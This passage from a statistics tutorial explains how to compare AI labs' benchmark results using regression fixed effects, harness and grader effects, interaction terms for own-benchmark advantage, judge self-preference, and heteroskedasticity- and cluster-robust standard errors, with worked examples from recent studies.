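In the multilingual study, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether answers had the right meaning in two of the three task types. Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-mark all 32,400 of these answers. GPT-4.1 passed 2,175 that Haiku had failed and failed 218 that Haiku had passed, so it was about 6 points more lenient. A fixed effect for the grader would remove those 6 points, but it would not remove a grader's bias towards its own lab's models, which is an interaction between grader and lab.

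### Test harnesses

Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether the model or the harness matters more. They ran each model in Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from any lab, and in the harness made by the model's own lab. Their regression has model effects, harness effects and an effect for each benchmark, which they treat as random, a variant that pulls noisy estimates towards their mean. With Claude Code as the baseline, the harness effects were:

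| Harness | Models it ran | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's | 0 (baseline) |
| Codex | OpenAI's | +4.5 points |
| Gemini CLI | Google's | −3.7 points |
| Terminus-2 | All | −4.2 points |

The harness effects span 8.7 points and the model effects span 45.1, from GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness, but the ratio depends heavily on which models were included. The effects of the strongest models from the three labs span only 10.6 points, slightly more than the harness effects.

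The labs' own harnesses are also nested within labs, because no lab's models ran in another lab's harness. Terminus-2 is therefore the only link between labs, and the regression compares the labs' average strength using only their Terminus-2 scores. The +4.5 effect for Codex is the difference between the 8.7 points OpenAI's models gained by moving from Terminus-2 to Codex and the 4.2 points Anthropic's models gained by moving from Terminus-2 to Claude Code. Codex may be the better harness, or Terminus-2 may suit OpenAI's models badly, and the scores fit both explanations equally well.

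The result of the comparison can depend on the choice of harness. The estimates give Opus 4.6 a lead of 5.0 points over GPT-5.4 if both run in the same harness, but 0.5 points if each runs in its own lab's harness.

Running every model in every harness avoids the nesting problem. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this design, with repeated runs, to separate the harness effect from the interaction between model and harness. This interaction can be substantial. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares results on questions for general-purpose assistants, found that the harness effect differed significantly between models, and that Claude Opus gained most from structured harnesses on the harder questions. A regression with a single effect per harness can't capture these differences between models.

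Whether to adjust for the harness depends on whether the aim is to rank models or complete systems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimates the reliability of rankings on nine benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that chance and test conditions do not affect relative scores. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model–harness pairs and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone.

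On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark where the models ran in just two harnesses, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the models in more harnesses would increase reliability more.

### When a control removes part of the answer

With release-date effects, the regression compares each model with others from the same period. Without them, a lab whose models are newer on average looks better partly because the whole field has advanced. The labs' releases must overlap in time, or the regression cannot separate the effect of date from the effect of lab. The regression cannot include both date effects and model effects, since each model has only one release date.

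Adjusting for date can remove real differences in ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses factor analysis to find a few underlying scores, or factors, that explain why results on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared before adjusting for release date, and 59.6% after. Newer models are more capable, so at least part of that drop comes from removing real differences in capability.

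*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes a *bad control* as an added variable that makes a coefficient differ from the effect it is supposed to represent. Whether a control is bad therefore depends on which effect you want to estimate.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the clearest example. In the invented dataset, Lab A leads Lab C by 20 points. Suppose Lab A used ten times as much compute as Lab C, and evidence from other models shows that a tenfold increase is worth 15 points. The 20-point gap measures the difference in performance. Controlling for compute reduces the gap to 5 points, which measures efficiency, or how much better Lab A's models are than Lab C's for the same compute. Someone choosing a model to use needs the 20-point gap, because they benefit from a model's performance regardless of how much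 compute was used to train it.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked the efficiency question on purpose. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

log-odds of the score = constant + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + lab effect + error.

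The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 50%. The coefficient *b* is the change in log-odds for ten times as much compute. Its estimate is 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. There are three release periods. Ten well-known labs have their own effects, and the other labs form three groups by size, with the small labs as the baseline.

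Dividing a lab effect by *b* gives the equivalent difference in log<sub>10</sub> compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, and 1.407/0.789 = 1.78, so a small lab would need about 10<sup>1.78</sup>, or 60, times as much compute to match a Microsoft model from the same period. The factor is about 10 for OpenAI and 2.3 for DeepSeek.

By this measure Microsoft was about six times as efficient as OpenAI, yet the highest-scoring model in the data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The estimates are also rough, with a standard error of 0.692 on OpenAI's effect of 0.805. When Mertens and colleagues analysed only the 61 larger models from major labs, *b* fell to 0.467 and OpenAI's effect moved above Microsoft's. With a smaller *b*, the regression attributes less of a large model's score to compute and more to the lab.

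To see what drove progress at the frontier, they compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The estimated contributions, which don't quite add up because of rounding, were:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all labs | +0.7 |
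| Lab effect | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 |

GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone would have produced more than the whole gain. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, but across all 809 models it explained 32% of the variation in scores. Lab effects explained 14% to 18%, depending on whether the sample included the smaller labs.

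The lab effects barely changed when the regression handled release dates differently, with quarterly effects or a smooth trend. The compute figures are a bigger weakness, because those for GPT-4.5 and several other closed models are third-party estimates. Without those models, DeepSeek V3 becomes the best model of the last period, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8.

The share attributed to compute may also be too high. A lab's data and methods may improve as its budget grows within a period, and the regression attributes any improvement correlated with compute to compute itself. The data leave out reasoning models, which do much of their calculation while answering, so the 80–90% figure may not hold for more recent frontier models.

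### Matching the effects to the question

Each row in the following table assumes that the data contain the overlaps the comparison needs.

| Effects in the regression | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Lab | Which lab averaged highest on the prompts its models happened to answer? |
| Lab, category | Which lab scores higher within the same categories? |
| Lab, prompt | Which lab scores higher on the same prompts? |
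| Model, prompt | Which model scores higher on the same prompts? |
| Lab, prompt, release date | Which lab is ahead of other labs' models from the same period? |
| Lab, release date, training compute | Which lab gets the highest score from a given amount of compute? |
| Model, harness, prompt | Which model is stronger when the harness is the same? |
| Model–harness pair, prompt | Which complete system works best? |
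| Model, prompt, lab-by-category interaction | Where does a lab do better than its overall strength and the prompts' difficulty predict? |

### Measuring difficulty from the models under test

Some analysts replace prompt effects with a calculated difficulty score for each task and test whether a model's lead grows on harder tasks. If the score comes from the models being compared, the result is partly circular.

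Shi and colleagues define a task's difficulty as 1 minus its average score over all 16 combinations of model and harness. They find that the lead of the three strongest models over the other five is largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly because a task's average score limits how large the lead can be. The strongest models make up 6 of the 16 combinations, so on a task with an average score of 5%, their lead cannot exceed about 13 points even if all the other models score zero. On a task with an average score of 37.5%, the lead could reach 100 points.

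Including a lab's own score when estimating a field's difficulty understates the lab's advantage in that field. In the invented dataset, Lab B's residuals in the additive model were +8 in medicine and −4 in both coding and law, a difference of 12 points. But Lab B's own high score makes medicine look easier. Compared with the average of the other two labs, which is 46% in medicine, Lab B is 12 points ahead in medicine and 6 points behind in both coding and law, a difference of 18. Including the lab's own score therefore understates its advantage by a third when there are three labs, and would understate it by a twelfth if there were 12.

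In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measure a task's difficulty for each model by the median success rate of the other models. They count a task as unlocked if a model solves it in at least two independent attempts. A linear probability model relates this outcome to the model's release date, the task's difficulty, and the product of the two. On cybersecurity challenges of average difficulty, the probability of unlocking a task was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest, and the difference was larger on harder challenges.

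Leaving one model out of the difficulty measure is a limited remedy for comparing labs. If only Claude Opus 4.6 is left out, the measure still includes Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which may share its strengths. Leaving out all of a lab's models would be safer.

Leave-one-out difficulty also exaggerates overall gaps, because excluding a strong model's own scores makes its tasks look harder. In law, the other labs average 24% without Lab A and 34% without Lab C. Lab A is then 18 points above the other labs' average and Lab C is 12 below, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30. With averages over six models, the same calculation would add a fifth to every gap. McFadyen and colleagues use medians, for which the distortion is harder to predict. Leave-one-out difficulty is therefore best for finding where a lab does unusually well, while prompt effects are better for estimating its overall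 lead.

Neither method corrects for selecting tasks because particular models failed them. To build Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks, Shi and colleagues first kept only tasks on which Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. Some tasks will have passed this filter because of bad luck or weaknesses specific to those three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was then compared on the final set with eight models not used in the filter, which probably makes it look weaker than it is.

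## Interaction terms for a lab's advantage in one category

The additive model predicts that Lab B will score 50% in medicine, but Lab B scores 58%. An interaction term makes that 8-point leftover part of the model instead of part of the error:

score = overall mean + lab effect + category effect + interaction + error

Each combination of lab and category, or *cell*, has its own interaction. When all cells count equally, each effect is an average minus the overall mean, so subtracting both effects and the overall mean from the cell's mean leaves

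interaction = cell mean − lab mean − category mean + overall mean

For Lab B in medicine this gives 58 − 50 − 50 + 50 = +8. Statisticians call the calculation *double-centring* because it makes every row and column of the table average zero. The interactions in the other eight cells also equal the residuals of the additive model.

With all the interactions included, the model reproduces the nine success rates exactly. The only unexplained variation is between answers in the same cell, so an analyst needs the individual answers, or at least the number in each cell, to judge whether an interaction is larger than chance would produce.

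### Why an advantage is always relative

Like the leftovers, the interactions sum to zero for each lab and each category, because the lab and category effects already contain the averages. In a table with three labs and three categories, four interactions therefore determine the other five. With *L* labs and *K* categories, only (*L* − 1)(*K* − 1) interactions are free.

So no dataset can show every lab ahead in every category, or distinguish a category that is easy for everyone from one in which every lab has an advantage. If all three labs had trained heavily on medical texts and gained 10 points each in medicine, the category effect for medicine would rise and every interaction would stay the same, as if the questions had been 10 points easier. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as human doctors' scores on the same questions.

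Psychologists have the same problem with *differential item functioning*, where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five questions. At equal ability, one group does better than the other by 0.6 log-odds on the fourth question and 0.8 on the fifth, and equally well on the first three. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair will conclude that this group is 0.8 more able but has a disadvantage of 0.8 on each of the first three questions and 0.2 on the fourth. Both accounts predict the same answers. In the invented dataset, someone who treated medicine as the neutral category would likewise conclude that Lab B is 18 points worse than expected in both coding and law.

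Wallin and Huang also describe choosing between such accounts by picking the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which amounts to measuring a lab's gaps from their median. Lab B's gaps to the average of the other two labs are −6 points in coding, +12 in medicine and −6 in law. Relative to the mean of these gaps, 0, Lab B has a disadvantage in coding and law and an advantage in medicine. Relative to their median, −6, it has an 18-point advantage in medicine and no advantage or disadvantage in the other two categories.

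The second description is simpler, but it is right only if most categories have no lab-specific effects. If Lab B had also published the coding benchmark and gained 18 points there, the gaps would be +12, +12 and −6, and the median rule would give an 18-point weakness in law instead of two advantages.

Every lab can be ahead on its own benchmark even though the interaction terms sum to zero. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, found this pattern when 11 models graded one another's answers to questions about images. They double-centred the table of judges and answering models, which removes each judge's leniency and each model's ability. All 11 models had a positive interaction with themselves, averaging 2.6 points. If the signs were random and independent, all 11 would be positive about once in 2,000 times.

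Some studies centre the interactions in only one direction. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) subtracts each model's average interaction over all 5,761 questions of a reasoning benchmark, so a model's figure for a task shows how far the model departs from its own average. Two models can then both have positive figures on the same task, and the figures don't show which model has the advantage.

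### The same scores under different codings

Instead of making the interactions sum to zero, an analyst can choose a reference lab and a reference category and fix their interactions at zero. Many regression programs do this by default. Each remaining interaction is then a *double difference*: the lab's gap between a category and the reference category, minus the same gap for the reference lab. These are the medicine interactions under three conventions:

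| Convention | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions sum to zero | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Lab C and coding as reference | 0 | +18 | 0 (fixed) |
| Lab B and coding as reference | −18 | 0 (fixed) | −18 |

With Lab C as the reference, Lab A's term is (56 − 82) − (36 − 62) = 0, since both labs score 26 points lower in medicine than in coding. With Lab B as the reference, it is (56 − 82) − (58 − 66) = −18, because Lab B is unusual in scoring only 8 points lower in medicine. Lab A's scores are the same in both calculations, but a reader who saw only the −18 might conclude that Lab A is bad at medicine.

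All three conventions predict the same nine scores, and any double difference computed from them is the same. The best one to report depends on the question:

- For a cell that the analyst had reason to single out in advance, such as a lab's own benchmark, a double difference against the other labs and categories is the clearest choice.
- For a search through the whole table, the sum-to-zero interactions are better, because they treat all labs and categories alike.
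- Coding against a single reference lab makes sense when that lab has a natural role, for instance when a company wants to know whether to replace its current supplier.

The report should always name the labs and categories it compares and include the cell means, so that readers can calculate any other contrast.

### One constant for a lab's own benchmark

An analyst who is interested only in own-benchmark advantage doesn't need all the interactions. A single indicator is enough:

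score = overall mean + lab effect + category effect + *d* × (1 if the lab published the benchmark, 0 otherwise) + error

In the invented dataset, the indicator equals 1 only for Lab B in medicine. That cell has its own constant, so least squares estimates the lab and category effects from the other eight cells. Lab B trails Lab A by 16 points in both coding and law, and Lab A scores 56% in medicine, so the lab and category effects predict 40% for Lab B in medicine. Lab B scores 58%, so *d* is 18 points.

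The double difference between Lab B and the other two labs is the same number. Lab B beats their average by 12 points in medicine and trails it by 6 elsewhere, so the double difference is 12 − (−6) = 18.

Double-centring gave only 8 points from the same data because it compares Lab B's medicine score with averages that include that score. If Lab B's medicine score rises by 1 point, its lab mean and the medicine mean each rise by 1/3 of a point and the overall mean by 1/9. The interaction therefore rises by only

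1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 = (1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/3)

of a point, whereas *d* rises by a full point. In general,

interaction = (1 − 1/*L*)(1 − 1/*K*) × double difference

and here 18 × 4/9 = 8. The factor is 1/4 for two labs and two categories and 0.81 for ten of each. If seven more labs and seven more categories joined the comparison and fitted the additive pattern perfectly, Lab B's interaction in medicine would grow from 8 to 14.6 points without any change in its scores. The double difference would stay at 18, which is a good reason to report it when comparing tables of different sizes.

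The choice between 8 and 18 does not affect statistical significance. If all cells are equally noisy, the standard error of the double-centred term is also 4/9 as large. The standard error of the 18 points depends on how many prompts and models were used to estimate them.

### Several labs with their own benchmarks

When several labs have published benchmarks, a single own-benchmark indicator estimates their average advantage, and separate indicators estimate each lab's advantage. If each of *L* labs published one of *L* benchmarks, the single indicator's coefficient is the average own-benchmark interaction multiplied by *L*/(*L* − 1). For the 11 judges in the study by Sai Teja and colleagues, the average is 2.6 points, so the coefficient is 2.9. The average covers a wide range, from 0.5 points for one model to 12.9 for the smallest and weakest one.

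A common shortcut is to take a single difference between success rates, but this does not separate a lab's advantage in one category from the difficulty of the tasks or the lab's overall strength. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, compares each model's success on tasks written by its own family with its success on the rest. The model glm-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, but the family may have written easier tasks, in which case other models would do better on them too. Chen and Liu (2026), in *SemVerBench*, asked three models to propose difficult questions about software version rules. Gemini did significantly worse on the questions it had proposed, but this may only be because they were harder.

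*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) uses the other single difference. Its "Bias Index" is the average score of a family's models on a benchmark generated by that family, minus the average score of all other models on it. This subtraction removes the benchmark's difficulty but not the family's overall strength. Lab C's index in medicine would be 36 − 57 = −21 points, mostly because its model is the weakest in every category. The paper concludes that there was no advantage because the index was near zero for all four families, but a weak family with a real advantage could also have an index near zero.

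Single differences are hard to interpret for individual models, but their average over labs is more informative. If every lab has one model and one benchmark of its own, model strength and benchmark difficulty cancel in the average, which then equals the own-benchmark coefficient. The average difference in *DynamicMCPBench* was only +0.5 points, which is fairly good evidence that models have no general advantage on their own family's tasks.

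*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studies nine models as judges of one another's writing and their own. Its regression predicts a judge's rating from the judge's general leniency, the average rating three people gave the same answer, an indicator for the judge's own answers, and an indicator for answers by other models in the judge's family. The human ratings replace model effects and provide an outside standard of quality. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower.

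The family indicator matters for labs with several models. Without it, a judge that favoured all of its lab's models equally would seem to prefer itself less than it does, because the lab's other models would count as neutral comparisons.

### What the lab effect measures once interactions enter

Adding interactions can change the estimated gap between two labs' overall effects, because the gap may then refer to different categories:

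| Regression | Lab A's lead over Lab B | Categories it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 10 | Average of all three |
| All interactions, sum to zero | 10 | Average of all three |
| All interactions, coding as reference | 16 | Coding only |
| All interactions, medicine as reference | −2 | Medicine only |
| Own-benchmark indicator | 16 | All except Lab B's own benchmark |

*How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) gives the general rule that a main effect, such as a lab effect, applies where the other variable in the interaction is 0. With coding as the reference category, every category indicator is 0 for coding prompts, so the lab effects describe coding. Under the sum-to-zero convention, 0 corresponds to the average of the categories.

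That average gives each category the same weight, however many prompts the category contains. In the uneven evaluation of Labs A and B, the additive model gave Lab A a lead of 11.5 points. A model with all the interactions and the sum-to-zero convention gave a lead of 10 points.

Levy (2014), in *Using R formulae to test for main effects*, simulated an extreme case in which one group had true means of 1, 5 and 3 under three conditions and the other had 4, 2 and 3. Both groups average 3, and a test found no significant difference between their averages (*p* = 0.37). But a regression with the first condition as its reference would give a group effect of 3 points, the difference between the groups under that condition.

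The own-benchmark indicator also reduces the estimated lead of Lab B, which published the benchmark, over Lab C. The lead is 10 points in the additive model but 4 with the indicator, because the regression now attributes 18 points of Lab B's medicine score to the own-benchmark advantage. If that advantage is a real strength in medicine, 4 points understates how much better Lab B's model is across the three categories.

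### Testing all interactions at once

To test whether there are any interactions at all, an analyst fits the model with and without them and compares the *residual sum of squares* (RSS), which is the total of the squared errors. The test statistic is

*F* = [(RSS without − RSS with)/(number of free interactions)] / [RSS with/(number of answers − number of cells)]

and values well above 1 are evidence of interactions. Suppose each of the nine cells in the invented dataset has 100 independent answers. Adding the interactions lowers the RSS from 195.0 to 193.6. There are four free interactions, so *F* is 1.66 and the *p*-value is 0.16. By this test, the differences between categories could easily be due to chance.

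A test of the own-benchmark indicator alone gives a *p*-value of 0.01. The indicator lowers the RSS by as much as the four interactions do together, but its *p*-value is smaller because the test has to allow for only one chance to find a pattern instead of four. This result is valid only if the analyst decided to test Lab B's own benchmark before looking at the scores. Picking the largest of nine interactions and testing it as if it were the only candidate would produce far too many false positives. Both *p*-values also require the 900 answers to be independent, which they are not if the labs answered the same prompts.

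For a model with random effects, such as a separate random difficulty for each prompt, Levy uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the two models. Levy also warns that deleting the lab effect from an R formula while keeping the interactions does not test that effect. If the categories are coded as labels, R adds a separate constant for every cell and fits the same model as before. To test the lab effect, the analyst must code the categories as numerical columns that sum to zero.

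### Empty cells

Many evaluation tables have gaps because some models were never tested on some benchmarks. If Lab C had no law score, eight cells would remain. Estimating the overall mean, two lab effects and two category effects would then leave only three free interactions, and the data would contain no information about Lab C's interaction in law.

The double-centring formula gives wrong answers when cells are missing. Without Lab C's 22% in law, the lowest score in the table, the overall mean rises from 50 to 53.5. The formula then gives Lab B an interaction of 58 − 50 − 50 + 53.5 = +11.5 in medicine, although Lab B's scores and the medicine average are unchanged. The regression with the own-benchmark indicator still correctly gives 18 points, because the remaining cells are enough to estimate every lab and category effect.

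Some missing results make the own-benchmark advantage impossible to estimate. If only Lab B's model had been tested on the medicine benchmark, its 58% score could reflect easy questions or an advantage of any size. This happens when a lab reports results on an internal benchmark without testing rival models on it.

### An interaction study of multilingual judges

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) applied double-centring to scores from six models that graded the work of coding agents. The judges scored 55 tasks from 0 to 100, with the grading prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, the judge that gave the higher scores in one language gave significantly lower ones than the other judge in another language.

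In their model, each judge has an overall effect and an interaction with each language. They prove that the zero-sum conditions make the interactions unique, because double-centring the cell means leaves only the interactions. Extra grading difficulty in a particular language does not bias the result, provided that it affects all judges equally. GPT-4o's estimated interaction was +11.8 points in English and −20.6 in Spanish.

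The method cannot detect a shift that all the judges share. If every judge scored Swahili 5 points too low, the interactions would not change, and correcting the error would require human ratings or a trusted reference judge. The method also cannot separate a judge's general weakness in a language from failures on a few kinds of task in that language.

Mahmood and colleagues then subtracted the interactions from the scores, which makes the gap between any two judges the same in every language. The rankings in all eight languages therefore have to match on the data used for the calculation. On tasks left out of the calculation, the average rank correlation between languages rose from 0.650 to 0.902. This shows that the interactions are fairly stable from task to task, but not that the adjusted scores are more accurate.

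To check accuracy, they used a second dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers. The average verdict of five judges agreed with the human choice in 68.7% of cases before the adjustment and 76.6% after it. But the interactions in each language sum to zero across judges, so subtracting them cannot change an equally weighted average of the five. The gain must come from another part of the procedure.

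The researchers recommend subtracting the interactions only for users who need one ranking of judges for all languages. They warn against it when some judges are truly better in certain languages, because it removes useful information. In that case, the adjusted scores should serve only as a check on how much the ranking depends on the interactions.

The same danger exists when comparing labs. Subtracting the interactions from the invented dataset would raise Lab A's medicine score from 56% to 60% and lower Lab B's from 58% to 50%. A hospital that relied on the adjusted scores would choose Lab A, which would be a mistake if Lab B's model is really better at medicine, but probably the right choice if its training data included the benchmark's questions. The scores are the same in both cases, so the decision to subtract has to rest on other evidence.

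### Residuals from a regression of one benchmark on another

With only two benchmarks, some analysts use a simpler method. They predict the score on one benchmark from the score on the other and interpret the residual as a sign of specialization. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, did this for 34 models from ten labs, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The fitted line was

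GPQA = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench

A model above the line is stronger in science than its coding score predicts. Amin calls models within 5 points of the line balanced. The average residual was +5.5 points for Google, +3.1 for OpenAI and −6.9 for Anthropic, so Amin describes Anthropic's models as leaning towards coding.

The method resembles an interaction model. With two benchmarks, an AI model's interaction term for GPQA is based on its GPQA score minus its SWE-bench score. The term is half of how far that difference is above the average difference across models. The interaction model treats a point on one benchmark as equivalent to a point on the other, whereas Amin estimates from the data how many GPQA points correspond to one SWE-bench point, which helps when scores are more spread out on one benchmark than on the other.

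But the result then depends on which benchmark the analyst predicts. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.0% on GPQA and 41.0% on SWE-bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% and 80.6%. Amin's line puts o1 4 points further towards science than Gemini. Predicting SWE-bench from GPQA instead would give a slope of about 1.01 and put o1 23 points further away from coding than Gemini. Double-centring avoids this problem because it treats the two benchmarks symmetrically. Neither method can distinguish a model that is unusually good at science from one that is unusually bad at coding, because the two are equivalent when there are only two benchmarks.

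Errors in the input data also affected the published residuals. Anthropic reports a GPQA score of 89.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Amin used 74.1%. For two DeepSeek models, the supposed GPQA scores match the results on a different test, MMLU-Pro, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The following table keeps Amin's line and SWE-bench scores and replaces only the GPQA scores:

| Model | GPQA score used | GPQA score reported by the lab | Published residual | Corrected residual |
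|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1 | 89.9 | −13.1 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | +11.2 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.9 | 59.1 | +8.0 | −8.8 |

These corrections undo some of the main findings. Amin described Sonnet 4.6 as the most extreme coding specialist among recent models, but after correction it is close to the line. Anthropic's average changes from −6.9 to −4.7, which is inside the balanced range. Amin also reported that DeepSeek had moved steadily from science towards coding over four releases, with residuals of +11.2, +8.0, +2.2 and −4.7. The corrected residuals do not follow that trend. They are −13.7, −8.8, +2.2 and −4.7.

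GPT-5.4's residual rose by 7.8 points when it used more computation to answer. Amin concluded that extra computation shifts a model towards science. But the SWE-bench score in the data is 77.2% for both settings, so the 7.8 points are just the gain on GPQA. If OpenAI measured the coding score at only one setting, the extra computation may have improved coding just as much.

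## Standard errors for repeated prompts and few models

With the own-benchmark indicator, Lab B's estimated advantage in medicine was 18 percentage points. The estimate's standard error depends on which answers we treat as independent.

### Why the ordinary formula fails

Suppose that each lab's model answers 50 prompts per category, once each, which makes 450 answers. Any least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the scores. In the own-benchmark coefficient, single answers have these weights:

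| | Coding | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | +1/200 | −1/100 | +1/200 |
| Lab B | −1/100 | +1/50 | −1/100 |
| Lab C | +1/200 | −1/100 | +1/200 |

The ordinary standard error is

√(*s*² × Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>²)

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of answer *i*, Σ means the sum over all answers, and *s*² is the residual sum of squares divided by 444 (the 450 answers minus the six constants in the regression). For the 18 points it gives 9.9 points.

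This formula assumes that all answers have the same variance and that their errors are unrelated. The first assumption is usually false for 0/1 scores, because their variance, *p*(1 − *p*), changes with the success rate *p*. The variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The second assumption is false when several answers come from the same prompt.

Unequal variances distort standard errors most when the labs also have unequal numbers of prompts. Suppose one lab succeeds on 98% of 500 prompts and another on 60% of 50. The ordinary formula pools the variances, which gives most of the weight to the first lab's consistent answers, and yields a standard error of 3.0 points for the gap between the labs. The correct standard error is 7.0 points, nearly all of it from the second lab's 50 answers.

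### Corrections for unequal variances

The remedy is to replace the common *s*² with each answer's own squared residual, *e*<sub>i</sub>²:

√(Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>²*e*<sub>i</sub>²)

Statisticians call this a heteroskedasticity-consistent (HC) standard error, where "heteroskedasticity" means unequal variances. One squared residual is a poor estimate of one answer's variance, but the errors average out over hundreds of answers.

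The formula gives the 18-point estimate a standard error of 10.2 points with 50 prompts per category and 5.1 with 200. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +38 points with 50 prompts and from +8 to +28 with 200. The ordinary formula was nearly right here because the numbers of prompts are equal and no success rate is close to 0 or 100%.

This basic version, HC0, tends to be slightly too small, because least squares has fitted the constants to the same answers that supply the residuals. Three other versions correct for this:

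| Version | What it uses for each answer | Standard error with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | *e*<sub>i</sub>² | 10.2 |
| HC1 | *e*<sub>i</sub>² × *N*/(*N* − *k*) | 10.2 |
| HC2 | *e*<sub>i</sub>²/(1 − *h*<sub>i</sub>) | 10.3 |
| HC3 | *e*<sub>i</sub>²/(1 − *h*<sub>i</sub>)² | 10.3 |

*N* is the number of answers and *k* the number of constants. The *leverage* *h*<sub>i</sub>, between 0 and 1, measures how much an answer affects its own prediction. Lab B's medicine cell has its own constant, so each of its 50 answers has a leverage of 1/50. With only 10 prompts, the leverage would be 1/10, and HC3 would increase the cell's contribution to the variance by 23%.

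This is most extreme when the regression uses the table of nine success rates instead of the individual answers. Lab B's medicine score then has a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero. As a result, HC0 estimates zero error variance for the most important number in the table, and HC2 and HC3 are undefined because they divide zero by zero.

### The sandwich formula and its cluster-robust version

Regression software computes the variances of all the coefficients at once with the *sandwich formula*:

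*V* = (*X*′*X*)⁻¹ *M* (*X*′*X*)⁻¹

- *X* is a table of indicator values with one row per answer and one column per constant. *X*′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse.
- *M*, the filling of the sandwich, describes how much the errors vary. For HC0 it is Σ*e*<sub>i</sub>²*x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>′, where *x*<sub>i</sub> is row *i* of *X* written as a column.
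- *V* has the variances of the coefficients on its diagonal. Their square roots are the standard errors.

The cluster-robust version changes only the filling:

*M* = Σ<sub>g</sub> (*X*<sub>g</sub>′*e*<sub>g</sub>)(*X*<sub>g</sub>′*e*<sub>g</sub>)′

Here *g* runs over the clusters, *X*<sub>g</sub> contains the rows of *X* that belong to cluster *g*, and *e*<sub>g</sub> is the list of their residuals. For a single coefficient, the standard error becomes

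√(Σ<sub>g</sub> (Σ<sub>i in g</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*e*<sub>i</sub>)²)

so the formula adds up the weighted residuals within each cluster before squaring. The square of a sum includes the products of different answers' residuals, which is how the formula allows for any correlation within a cluster. It leaves out all products between clusters, so it is only right if errors in different clusters are uncorrelated. Most software also multiplies *V* by *G*/(*G* − 1) × (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *k*), where *G* is the number of clusters.

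### Shared prompts and repeated answers

Now suppose all three labs answer the same prompts, and every model fails a very hard medicine prompt. The residuals are −0.56 for Lab A, −0.58 for Lab B and −0.36 for Lab C. Lab B's answer has a positive weight and the others have negative weights, so the weighted residuals mostly cancel in the sum. With each prompt as a cluster, this prompt contributes only 3% as much to the variance as it would if the answers were independent.

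Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a useful approximation for the effect of clustering. It multiplies the variance by

1 + ρ<sub>w</sub>ρ<sub>e</sub>(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of answers per cluster, ρ<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between their errors, and ρ<sub>w</sub> measures how similar their weights are. Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. In a study of earnings that they describe, the errors of workers in the same US state had a correlation of only 0.032, but with 387 workers per state on average, the standard error of a state-level variable was 3.7 times the ordinary one.

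Repeated answers by one model to one prompt have the same weight, so ρ<sub>w</sub> is 1 and the standard error grows. When three labs answer the same prompt, their weights sum to zero and ρ<sub>w</sub> is −1/2. The factor is then 1 − ρ<sub>e</sub>, so the standard error shrinks.

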